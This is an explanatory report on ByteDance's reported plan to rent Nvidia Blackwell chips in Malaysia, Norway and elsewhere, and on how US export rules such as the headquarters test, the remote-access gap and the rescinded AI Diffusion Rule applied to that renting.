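# ByteDance's Reported Plan to Run Nvidia Blackwell Chips Outside China

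## The December 2024 report and why renting chips abroad was legal

ByteDance is the Beijing-based company behind the video app TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. It also develops AI models, including the one behind its chatbot Doubao. Training and running these models takes large numbers of specialized chips. The most sought-after come from the American company Nvidia, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In late December 2024, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that ByteDance planned to spend up to $7 billion in 2025 on access to Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. According to the report, ByteDance hoped to get Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. ByteDance called the report inaccurate.

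The December report was about renting chips, and even if it was right, renting them broke no US export rule. Export controls require a government license before certain goods, software or technology go to certain places, users or uses. A company that rents time on a chip in Malaysia uses it over a network while the chip stays in someone else's data center. US rules had no general license requirement for this kind of remote access until November 2026. Other ways for a Chinese company to get the same chips have very different legal consequences. If its foreign subsidiary buys them, the seller needs a US license. Smuggling them into China is diversion, which means moving a controlled chip to a place or user that the US government has not authorized.

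### What The Information reported

Qianer Liu and Juro Osawa wrote the story for The Information, a subscription site, and many people read about it in other outlets' summaries. According to TipRanks, a financial news site, ByteDance had recently told suppliers that it planned to spend up to $7 billion "to access Nvidia chips outside China in 2025". That figure came from one person involved in the plan. According to DCD, a data center trade publication, two people told The Information that ByteDance's co-founder, Zhang Yiming, had talked with data center operators in Southeast Asia and elsewhere about Blackwell capacity once the chips became available. They also said that ByteDance had told some suppliers to expect it to spend more than $20 billion in 2025 on AI chips, data centers and other infrastructure such as undersea cables. The $7 billion was part of that total, and ByteDance had not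 yet settled its budget.

ByteDance already used Hopper chips in data centers outside China, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans to invest billions in Nvidia AI chips*. Its plan for 2025 was to expand this practice with better chips.

The figure comes from one unnamed person and describes a plan. What a customer tells its suppliers about next year's spending is also a poor guide to what it will spend, because a buyer may talk of a very large order in the hope of earlier delivery and better prices. The Financial Times lent the figure some support in January 2025, when it reported that ByteDance would put more than $12 billion into AI infrastructure that year. According to a summary by TechNode (2025), a site that covers Chinese technology, about $5.5 billion of this would buy chips in China and about $6.8 billion would go abroad, to train models on Nvidia chips. The overseas figure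 nearly matches The Information's, but the totals differ. The Information's larger total included undersea cables, and the two publications may have defined "AI infrastructure" differently. It is also unclear whether they spoke to different people. Together, the reports make an overseas budget of several billion dollars plausible but do not confirm it.

ByteDance denied both stories. A spokesperson called the claims about Nvidia chip purchases inaccurate, TechNode reported. In Pandaily's *The Vice President of Douyin Responds to ByteDance's Purchase of Nvidia Chips* (2025), Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin Group, says that many aspects of the reports are inaccurate and that the numbers are wrong. Li adds that the company's systems department handles computing procurement and data center construction, and that Zhang has never taken part. Nvidia declined to comment. ByteDance responded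 to the Financial Times story by saying that the "anonymously sourced information about our plan is incorrect", according to Inside Telecom's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Plans to Spend $12 bln on AI Chips*.

These replies dispute the amounts, the purchases and Zhang's role, but they don't address whether ByteDance rented Nvidia chips outside China or wanted Blackwell capacity there. A company that rents chips can truthfully deny buying them. The denial therefore gives good reason to distrust the $7 billion figure and the account of Zhang negotiating personally, but little reason to doubt that ByteDance rented chips.

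Much of the coverage had turned "access" into "purchase" before ByteDance answered. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Plans USD 7 Billion NVIDIA AI Chip Purchase in 2025* (2024) relied on a TechCrunch article about The Information's article, and described a plan to "procure" chips from regions outside China. SiliconANGLE's *TikTok parent ByteDance plans to spend $7B on cloud-based GPUs this year* (2025) correctly says that ByteDance sought to rent access to chips, not buy them. Other details also grew as outlets repeated the story. In The Decoder's version, Zhang told suppliers that ByteDance's AI investment would surpass that of other Chinese technology giants. In SiliconANGLE's, it would dwarf the spending of all its rivals combined. The difference between renting and buying matters far more, because a purchase by ByteDance would have needed a license that the US government was very unlikely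 to grant.

### How much computing $7 billion would rent

Anton Shilov's *ByteDance plans to sidestep U.S. sanctions by renting Nvidia GPUs*, in Tom's Hardware, uses a price of about $1.30 an hour for one H100. At that price, renting one chip nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) costs $11,388, so by a rough estimate $7 billion would rent 614,682 of them for a year. For comparison, ByteDance had reportedly bought a little over 200,000 of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in 2024.

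The number of chips the budget covers depends heavily on the assumed rental price. Shilov used $1.33 an hour, the lowest American rate for customers who made long commitments. At $2.50, a plausible rate at the time for renting an H100 without such a commitment, one chip would cost $21,900 a year. The same budget would then cover about 320,000 chips, just over half as many as at Shilov's rate.

Both numbers are estimates of how many chips ByteDance could have rented if it had spent the full $7 billion on rental and run every chip from the start of January to the end of December. They are also based on H100 prices, although Zhang's reported talks were aimed at getting Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip does more work per hour but costs more to rent, so the same money would have paid for fewer of them. Shilov doubted that the Middle East and Asia had 615,000 H100s to rent out, or that ByteDance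 had a use for so many. Still, the reported sum would have paid for computing on the scale of hundreds of thousands of H100s, which is why The Information could describe ByteDance as a potential top customer for Nvidia's hardware.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the relevant export controls, which are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which is important for Nvidia because its advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

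On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require licenses for sending advanced AI chips to China. Its stated aim was to slow China's military modernization, and it argued that AI models trained on such chips could improve weapons and surveillance systems. The 2022 test was based on a chip's processing power and its interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, such as the H800, that kept most of the processing power but had slower links. According to the National Law Review, BIS dropped the bandwidth test in October 2023, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip from the controls.

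Since then the main measure has been total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. Chip makers count each such step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually just the speed printed on the data sheet, and the formula shortens to:

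TPP = peak operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length largely cancels that advantage. If different lengths give different results, the highest counts. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). At 16 bits it is half as fast, so the TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips part of the work, but BIS uses the ordinary, "dense" figure.

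The strictest control covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per area of silicon is high enough. The second provision stops designers from avoiding the control by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The B200, a Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion dense operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of about 36,000. The H20 could still go to China at the end of 2024. It performs about 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of roughly 2,400, just below the threshold for a weaker tier of controls.

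BIS reviewed applications to ship chips above the export-control threshold to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would refuse unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to. ByteDance therefore could not simply order Blackwell chips for its data centers in China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for certain chips in January 2026, a year after ByteDance's reported plan.

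### Why a rental needed no license

A Chinese company could avoid a ban on shipments to China by putting its data center in another country. BIS anticipated this in 2023 and added what lawyers call a headquarters test. In countries where the chips had not needed a license, a seller now needed one if it knew they were destined for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. This applied wherever the unit placing the order was located, so a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore counted as Chinese. BIS's policy was to presume denial for such buyers. The test also covers Macau and other places under a US arms embargo.

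The test is still in force. Exporters began to doubt this after BIS announced in 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the agency had moved the relevant text into. On May 31, 2026, BIS said that the requirement predated the scheme and still applied to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

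So ByteDance could not freely buy the chips, either in China or through a subsidiary, but a Malaysian or American data center company could. Malaysia was outside the groups of countries for which the 2023 rule required a license, so a non-Chinese operator there could receive H100s or Blackwell chips without one. Sellers did need a license for other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because BIS worried that chips sent there would move on to China. BIS reviewed those applications with a presumption of approval if the recipient had no Chinese parent.

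In the last step, the operator lets ByteDance use the chips. If the operator bought them intending ByteDance to be its main tenant, one might well say in ordinary speech that they were "destined for" a Chinese company. But BIS had long taken a narrower view of what counts as an export, in an opinion it wrote for a much more basic kind of cloud computing.

In January 2009, BIS told a company that had asked about renting out computing capacity over the internet that the EAR did not apply (BIS 2009). The provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so there is nothing to license. BIS added that the provider would not normally be the exporter of the results of the customer's computations, and that it did not have to ask about the customer's nationality.

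Under the opinion, a provider that sent its customer controlled software, or technical manuals that were not publicly available, would still be exporting them. An American provider would also need a license if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid this rule by ignoring warning signs. Training a commercial language model does not fall into any of these categories. But BIS tied its answer to the facts in the 2009 request, which concerned customers who stored data or ran programs on shared machines, not a single tenant with thousands of AI chips.

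BIS applied the same reasoning to software five years later. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned a company that wanted to let foreign customers use programs on its servers without downloading them. BIS found that this did not export software, because the program stayed on the server and only the user's data traveled. It did not rule out that technology might cross the border this way.

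Together, the two opinions settled how the industry read the law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have required a license. According to The Decoder, when reporters asked about a cluster in Malaysia that served ByteDance, an Nvidia spokesman said that "by design" the rules allow clouds outside the controlled countries. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying this because it sells the chips for such clouds, but it was correct that the rules allowed them.

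ByteDance had reportedly used the same reasoning inside the United States. In June 2024, Anissa Gardizy reported in The Information's *China's Nvidia Loophole* that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle, citing two people with knowledge of the arrangement. The servers were in the US and contained H100s, which ByteDance used to train AI models, according to Engadget's *TikTok’s AI efforts reportedly exploit loopholes to use premium Nvidia chips*. This case is even simpler than Malaysia because no one had to export the chips. Gardizy also reported that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other cloud providers, and that Alibaba and Tencent had talked to Nvidia about getting chips for data centers they would run in the US themselves.

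The US had not prohibited ByteDance from using American cloud services at the time of the December plan, as the Oracle rental shows. Some accounts of the plan got this wrong. Tom's Hardware, for example, wrote that such a prohibition had forced ByteDance to look to Asia and the Middle East. One possible reason for going abroad is that, at the end of 2024, the US government was working on rules that would have restricted Chinese companies' use of American clouds.

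BIS had seen the gap well before ByteDance's suppliers heard about the reported $7 billion plan. In 2023, it justified the headquarters test by the danger that Chinese companies would set up servers in other countries and keep training AI models there. Rented servers would serve that purpose equally well, but the test covered only servers the companies owned. In the same document, BIS asked the public what further rules might be needed for customers who develop large AI models on rented infrastructure, and asked cloud providers whether they could tell when a customer was doing so. Fourteen months later, when The Information published its report, BIS still had no rule in force that required a license for such rentals.

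## The chips ByteDance gained access to in Malaysia and Norway

By late 2026, news reports and a company filing had shown that ByteDance had access to Blackwell chips outside China. The best-documented case is in Norway, where it rented 2,304 of them from Nscale, a British company. A far larger plan, for about 36,000 chips in Malaysia, became public in March 2026, but it is unclear how much the operator, Aolani Cloud, has built. Both cases fit The Information's account of what ByteDance wanted, but the 2025 spending they reveal is a tiny fraction of $7 billion.

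### The plan for 36,000 chips in Malaysia

Aolani rents out AI servers in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, it was founded in late 2023 and has a holding structure in the Cayman Islands. The company says its headquarters are in Singapore. The Cayman Islands do not publish lists of shareholders, so outsiders cannot easily tell who ultimately owns it. Under the headquarters test, Aolani's suppliers would need a US license to sell it advanced chips if its ultimate parent were in China. Nvidia says its finance and compliance teams clear every cloud partner before the partner can receive any of these chips.

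In February 2025, about two months after The Information's report, Aolani began leasing servers with H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance. This was the kind of deal the report had described, but it was small and used older chips. Even in March 2026, all of Aolani's hardware was worth only about $100 million, enough for roughly 3,000 H100s and their servers.

On March 12, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance and Aolani were planning a much larger deployment, in which Aolani would install about 500 GB200 NVL72 racks in Malaysia. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of about 36,000. Aolani would buy the racks from Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to The Standard's *Chinas ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips WSJ reports*, the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through", which works out to about $5 million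 a rack.

ByteDance could not have installed these racks in China. The US government began allowing some exports of the older H200 there in January 2026 but still barred Blackwell chips, as The Decoder noted. Chinese customs at first refused to let the H200s in, and US officials reported that Nvidia had not yet sold any there, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia*.

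Under the plan, Aolani would own and operate the racks, and ByteDance would use them over a network. It is less clear who would own the buildings. Aolani's later expansion plans consist of agreements to take capacity at several sites, which suggests it rents space in other companies' data centers.

The biggest unknown is who was paying for the racks, which would cost 25 times as much as all the hardware Aolani then had. Tom's Hardware found the source of the funding unclear, although someone had reportedly made the first payments. Banks may have lent against ByteDance's promise to pay rent, as a bank did in Norway, and ByteDance may also have paid some rent in advance. Neither would make ByteDance the owner of the racks. But the more of the purchase it financed, the more the deal would resemble a purchase by ByteDance itself, for which the seller would have needed a license.

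### What Aolani had built by late 2026

In September 2026, Aolani (2026) announced that it would install 22,000 more Nvidia chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000. This means Aolani had already installed about 26,000 other chips or expected to have them by then. Some of these must be older H100s. Even if ByteDance rented all 26,000, they would fall about 10,000 short of the cluster the Wall Street Journal described. The 22,000 new chips do not appear to be the rest of the same order, because they are a later version, Blackwell Ultra. The plan may have shrunk, or Aolani may expect some of the racks only after early 2027.

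By October, Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). A GB200 rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 60 megawatts before cooling. The whole cluster could therefore have fitted into 80 megawatts, but Aolani may have wanted some of that capacity for its other chips. It had also signed letters of intent, which are usually not binding, for another 500 megawatts to open from the second half of 2027.

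Aolani named no customer in either announcement, so ByteDance's rental of H100s from February 2025 is the only part of its reported activity in Malaysia that reporters have described as operating. Aolani clearly grew a lot during 2026, and ByteDance may well be using many of the new chips, but nobody has shown publicly that the 36,000-chip cluster exists.

### Nvidia's defense of the deal

Nvidia did not object to the Malaysian plan. Its spokesperson said that the rules allow such clouds "by design", and told Tom's Hardware that sales to them would bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States. The spokesperson argued that American companies had already lost the Chinese market because of export controls, and that the country must not lose the rest of Asia in the same way.

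Nvidia was right that the deal was legal, but its phrase "by design" is open to doubt. BIS certainly meant to let foreign companies build clouds with American chips. It is much less clear that the agency meant to let Chinese companies rent those chips in bulk, since in 2023 it had asked the public whether that practice called for new rules.

The economic argument depends on what would happen without the sale. If Aolani would otherwise buy Chinese chips, then blocking the deal means Nvidia loses a customer and a rival such as Huawei benefits. But ByteDance went abroad because it wanted Nvidia's chips, which suggests that it had no equally good substitute. Nvidia's argument also leaves out the effect on other American companies. According to The Decoder, ByteDance has more than a dozen AI apps and wants to challenge Google and OpenAI around the world, so the sale strengthens one of their competitors.

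### Nscale's chips in Norway

The evidence from Norway is better because it comes partly from a loan contract. In September 2026, Nscale filed a prospectus to sell shares in New York. The company warned investors that it depended on a few large customers but did not name the largest. The Financial Times identified it as ByteDance, which had rented the chips through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, or about $24 million of $33 million.

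*ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes the supporting document that names Spring, a $105 million loan agreement to finance 2,304 B200 chips at Nscale's data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The parties signed the agreement, with Macquarie Bank as the lenders' agent, on June 12, 2025, and revised it that September. It cites a cloud services contract between Spring and an Nscale company. Neither the agreement nor the prospectus names ByteDance, so the case for ByteDance's involvement depends on its link to Spring. The Financial Times made that link, and *Nscale’s $35 billion IPO is heavily dependent on ByteDance’s access* (Edwards, 2026) cites an earlier Forbes article for it.

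These documents provide most of the details about Norway that are still missing for Malaysia. Nscale runs the data center, lenders financed the chips, and Spring rents them for ByteDance's use. Because Spring rented the chips instead of buying them, nobody needed a US license.

The revenue also shows that ByteDance was using chips in 2025. Spring's $24 million is about $10,400 per chip. If a B200 rented for $3 an hour, that would pay for almost five months of continuous use, which is plausible for a cluster that Nscale financed in June. Nscale's Glomfjord site was six months behind schedule in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026). But since Spring had already paid for service there, the delay probably affects other parts of the site.

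ByteDance may have rented much more from Nscale in 2026. An unnamed customer provided about $73 million, or 52%, of Nscale's $140.6 million revenue in the first half of the year. If this was ByteDance, it cannot have been paying for the 2,304 chips alone, because that would be more than $7 per chip per hour. ByteDance also leases capacity from Nscale in Iceland, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026).

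That article puts the total value of Nscale's agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies at about $3 billion. The figure comes from unnamed Financial Times sources, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) labels it a rumor. The agreements are at different stages, and ByteDance's share is unknown. When Nscale was 11 months old, it tried to raise about $2.7 billion for data centers, partly to serve ByteDance, according to GuruFocus' *Startup Nscale Aims for $2.7 Billion AI Play*.

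Macquarie's loan required Nscale to monitor how Spring used the chips and to report suspicious configurations, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*. The bank was stricter in this respect than BIS, which had told a cloud provider in 2009 that it did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

Macquarie had a financial interest in Nscale's work with ByteDance, since Nscale needs the rent from ByteDance to repay the bank. By December 2026, Macquarie's loans for that work, which is in Norway and Iceland, had reached $332 million, according to CFi.CN's *美AI芯片管制升级威胁Nscale数十亿融资扩张* (2026), and Macquarie could demand early repayment if export controls ended it. That became a real risk in November 2026, when a new rule required Nscale to get a US license to keep serving ByteDance.

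The suppliers of the Glomfjord servers pose a separate risk. Faisal, citing the Financial Times, identifies them as Kaytus and Aivres, which also appears in the Malaysian plan. Both are subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese technology group. The US government has put Inspur on its Entity List over allegations that it provided technology to the Chinese military. Sellers need a license to supply companies on the list. ByteDance and the two subsidiaries are not on it.

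### How much computing power this adds up to

TPP makes the deployments comparable. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. The version in a GB200 rack is slightly faster. It performs about 5,000 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 40,000. The Malaysian cluster would have a total TPP of 1.3 billion to 1.4 billion, depending on which figure one uses. The last column of the table divides each total by the H100's TPP of about 15,800.

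| Place | Blackwell chips | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s | What reports establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia (Aolani) | 36,000 | 1.3–1.4 billion | 82,000–91,000 | Planned, with first payments reportedly made |
| Norway (Nscale) | 2,304 | 83 million | 5,200 | Rented to ByteDance in 2025 |
| Indonesia | over 7,000 | over 250 million | over 16,000 | Under consideration in March 2026 |

With $7 billion, ByteDance could have rented the equivalent of 320,000 to 615,000 H100s for a year. Even the full Malaysian cluster would be far smaller than that, and it was planned for 2026 or later. Known spending in 2025 was smaller still, probably less than 2% of $7 billion. Spring paid Nscale about $24 million. Aolani's rent from ByteDance is not public, but it is unlikely to have exceeded $100 million, the value of all the hardware Aolani had.

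The chips in Malaysia and Norway are a minimum for what ByteDance has gained access to outside China. Rental contracts are usually private, and the Norwegian one became public only because Nscale wanted to sell shares. ByteDance also reportedly rented H100s from Oracle in the United States in 2024 and may have continued. The evidence therefore supports the part of The Information's report about Blackwell chips and operators in Southeast Asia, but it is little help in judging the $7 billion figure.

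The Wall Street Journal reported the Indonesian cluster in the table, and it is unclear whether ByteDance went ahead with it. The cluster is separate from the roughly 6,000 chips that Tencent agreed to rent from Nscale in Indonesia.

In January 2025, Thailand's Board of Investment approved a plan by TikTok's Singapore company to invest 126.8 billion baht (about $3.8 billion) in data hosting in the country. The plan shows that ByteDance was willing to spend billions on infrastructure in the region, but it isn't evidence of access to Blackwell chips, since storing and delivering videos mostly takes ordinary servers.

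### What ByteDance uses the chips for

The Wall Street Journal's sources said ByteDance wanted the Malaysian cluster for AI research and development outside China and to meet growing demand for AI from customers around the world, according to Reuters' summary of the report. Research and development at an AI company normally includes training new models, as ByteDance had reportedly done on the chips it rented from Oracle.

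A company can train a model in one country, then copy its files to another and run it on different chips. According to The Online Citizen, Chinese technology companies often train models in Southeast Asia on Nvidia's chips and can then run them in China on chips from Huawei and other local makers. If ByteDance does the same, people in China also benefit from the chips in Malaysia. But the outlet's account describes the industry in general, and there is no direct evidence of which models, if any, ByteDance has moved to China this way.

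Less is known about the chips in Norway. The Forbes article that linked Spring to ByteDance was about four generative AI apps ByteDance had launched. That is consistent with ByteDance serving AI to users abroad, but it does not show what Spring ran in Glomfjord.

ByteDance could also use such chips to run TikTok's recommendation system, which uses AI models to choose which videos to show. The accounts of the Malaysian and Norwegian deals contain no evidence of this.

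### A Blackwell rack in Shanghai

In Malaysia and Norway, the chips were to stay in the operator's data center, whereas a case Bloomberg reported in November 2026 involves diversion. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged hardware in a Shanghai data center as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. The loan documents included the serial number of a GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips. A second company had described a server with Blackwell chips at the same site when it took out a loan in late 2025.

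Sending Blackwell chips to China has always required a US license, and President Trump has said he does not want them to go there. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. A rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms and is about the size of a very large refrigerator.

Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte declined to name the first buyer, and it is unclear how the rack reached China, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Smugglers often route such equipment through a country without restrictions, and it may pass through several companies on the way.

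ByteDance was neither of the two borrowers, so the rack is not evidence against it. But the rack does show that renting leaves more control over the chips than smuggling. Nscale can cut off ByteDance's access to the chips in Norway if the law requires it, and its lender can insist on knowing how ByteDance uses them. The company that sold a rack can no longer cut off access or insist on knowing how it is used once the rack is in Shanghai.

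## Proposed cloud rules and the AI Diffusion Rule

Between January 2024 and mid-2026, the US government tried several times to limit or monitor how Chinese companies use advanced chips outside China. None of these efforts stopped ByteDance from renting chips in Malaysia or Norway. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to doing so. It would have capped the number of advanced chips Malaysia could import and restricted the training of very large models for Chinese customers, but BIS never enforced it.

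### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made them collect every customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses, and verify the identity of the foreign ones. If a customer was a company, they would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. They would have had to file a report when a foreign customer could use their servers to train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The government's main worry was hackers who rent American servers. The proposal was based on two executive orders, not on export control law.

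The proposed cloud rule would have covered the H100s that ByteDance reportedly rented from Oracle in the United States. Oracle would have had to verify that its customer was ByteDance and report the training if the models were large enough. But Oracle could have kept renting out the chips, because the proposal let the government block customers only over malicious cyber activity.

The proposal would not have covered the Malaysian deal. Its duties applied to American companies and, through them, to foreign resellers, which rent out capacity they buy from an American cloud. Aolani has its headquarters in Singapore and rents out its own servers, so it is neither. The same goes for Nscale, which is British. A legal analysis in JD Supra (2024) also concluded that, on its face, the proposal did not apply to cloud providers outside the US. The proposal even exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American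 providers, so an American company could probably have served ByteDance from a subsidiary's data center in Malaysia without reporting anything.

The proposal was still pending when The Information published its report in December 2024. A month later, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the training reports.

### How many chips Malaysia could have imported

BIS released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, about two weeks after The Information's report. No evidence shows that the report led to the rule, which BIS was already preparing. In the rule's introduction, which appears in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS wrote that the changes followed "extensive U.S. government consideration" and cited a related October 2024 rule on foreign data centers.

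The rule would have required a license to send the most powerful chips, including the H100 and the B200, anywhere in the world. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, lists 18 allies whose companies could receive chips in any of those countries under an exemption from licensing. Norway and the United Kingdom are on the list, so Nscale could have used the exemption for its Norwegian site. BIS would have continued to presume denial for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. For all other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, BIS would normally have approved applications until the country reached a cap, and then refused them.

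The cap was a total of 790 million TPP per country installed from 2025 through 2027, excluding chips delivered before 2025. An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the cap equals about 50,000 H100s, which agrees with the estimate of roughly 50,000 high-end chips in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Because Blackwell chips are more powerful, the cap would have allowed only about 20,000 to 22,000 of them. The planned cluster of 36,000 in Malaysia would have needed 1.6 to 1.8 times the country's allowance.

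There were two ways around this limit. The US could double a country's cap if that country's government gave certain assurances. The cluster would have fitted under a doubled cap, leaving less than a fifth of the allowance for everyone else in Malaysia. An operator could also apply to become a validated end user, a company that BIS has vetted in advance. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that these companies had separate allowances that did not count toward the national cap. The table compares these limits with the planned cluster.

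| Limit or cluster | Total TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| National cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap, if doubled | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One vetted operator in one country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One vetted operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Planned cluster in Malaysia | 1.3–1.4 billion | 82,000–91,000 |

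If BIS had approved Aolani, the company could have installed all 36,000 chips by the end of 2025 without using any of Malaysia's cap. The rule also exempted small orders, letting a buyer in a middle-tier country import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. All of Aolani's hardware in March 2026 was equivalent to roughly 3,000 H100s, so the company could have built most of its early business with ByteDance under this exemption.

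The cap would therefore have been a serious obstacle only for a large operator that BIS had not vetted. It is uncertain whether Aolani could have passed the vetting. BIS would have examined its owners for Chinese influence, and their identities are not publicly known. The Malaysian government would have needed an arrangement with the US. Aolani would also have had to meet the US government's security standard for clouds that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. Finally, it would have had to show that it could verify that the chips were still in Malaysia, for example by measuring how quickly they responded to nearby servers.

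A vetted operator like Aolani would have had to report its chip inventory and customer list to BIS twice a year. BIS would then have known that ByteDance was renting its chips from Aolani.

### What ByteDance could still have rented

The rule restricted chip rental for training very large models, but it did not prohibit renting chips to Chinese companies in general. BIS based the rental restrictions on a new control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. According to Perkins Coie, the control covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private. A model was exempt if its training took less computing than it would take to match the best model with public weights.

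Without BIS authorization, vetted operators and companies that used the exemption for allies could not rent out chips to train such a model for a customer from outside the allied countries. BIS told other cloud companies to ask whether the customer intended to export the finished model. The rule also extended export controls to large closed models trained abroad on US-controlled chips. ByteDance would have needed a license to copy such a model from Malaysia to China, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial. This would have addressed the practice of training models in Southeast Asia and running them in China, at least for the largest models.

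How much this would have limited ByteDance depends on how long its rented chips would take to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A chip in a GB200 rack performs up to about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, half its speed at 8 bits. At 40% of that 16-bit speed, a reasonable assumption for a training run, the 36,000 chips in Malaysia would reach the threshold in about 32 days. The 2,304 slightly slower chips in Norway would need about a year and a half. The rule would thus have restricted what ByteDance could train in Malaysia but hardly affected its work in Norway.

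ByteDance could also have kept renting chips for inference, or running a finished model for users. The rule explicitly allowed this, and BIS wrote that it would prohibit such rentals only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. So ByteDance could still have used the Malaysian cluster to serve its customers around the world.

### Why BIS dropped the rule

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffery Kessler, who heads the agency, told his staff not to enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argues that the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule's text remained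 in the regulations until November 2026.

Nvidia had spoken out against the rule, according to Kharon, a company that analyzes trade and sanctions risks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that partner and allied governments had protested too. Their complaint had some basis, since the list of 18 allies left out NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

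When the Biden administration issued the rule, it argued in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the rule "streamlines licensing hurdles for both large and small chip orders" and would help the world's AI run on American technology under proper security standards. BIS added that a three-year plan would make the controls more predictable for industry.

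The claim about streamlining was true for some countries but not for Malaysia. Sellers had needed licenses for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023, so an exemption for small orders made that trade easier. They had needed no license to supply a non-Chinese operator in Malaysia, so the rule would have added a burden for large orders there.

In its announcement, BIS objected to the rule's burden on companies and friendly countries, not to its limits on training models for Chinese companies. BIS could have kept those limits and dropped the caps, but it stopped enforcing both. National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* concludes that the decision appears to have reopened the cloud loophole. In practice, the loophole had never closed, because companies had never had to comply with the rule.

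### Guidance from BIS and a new permit in Malaysia

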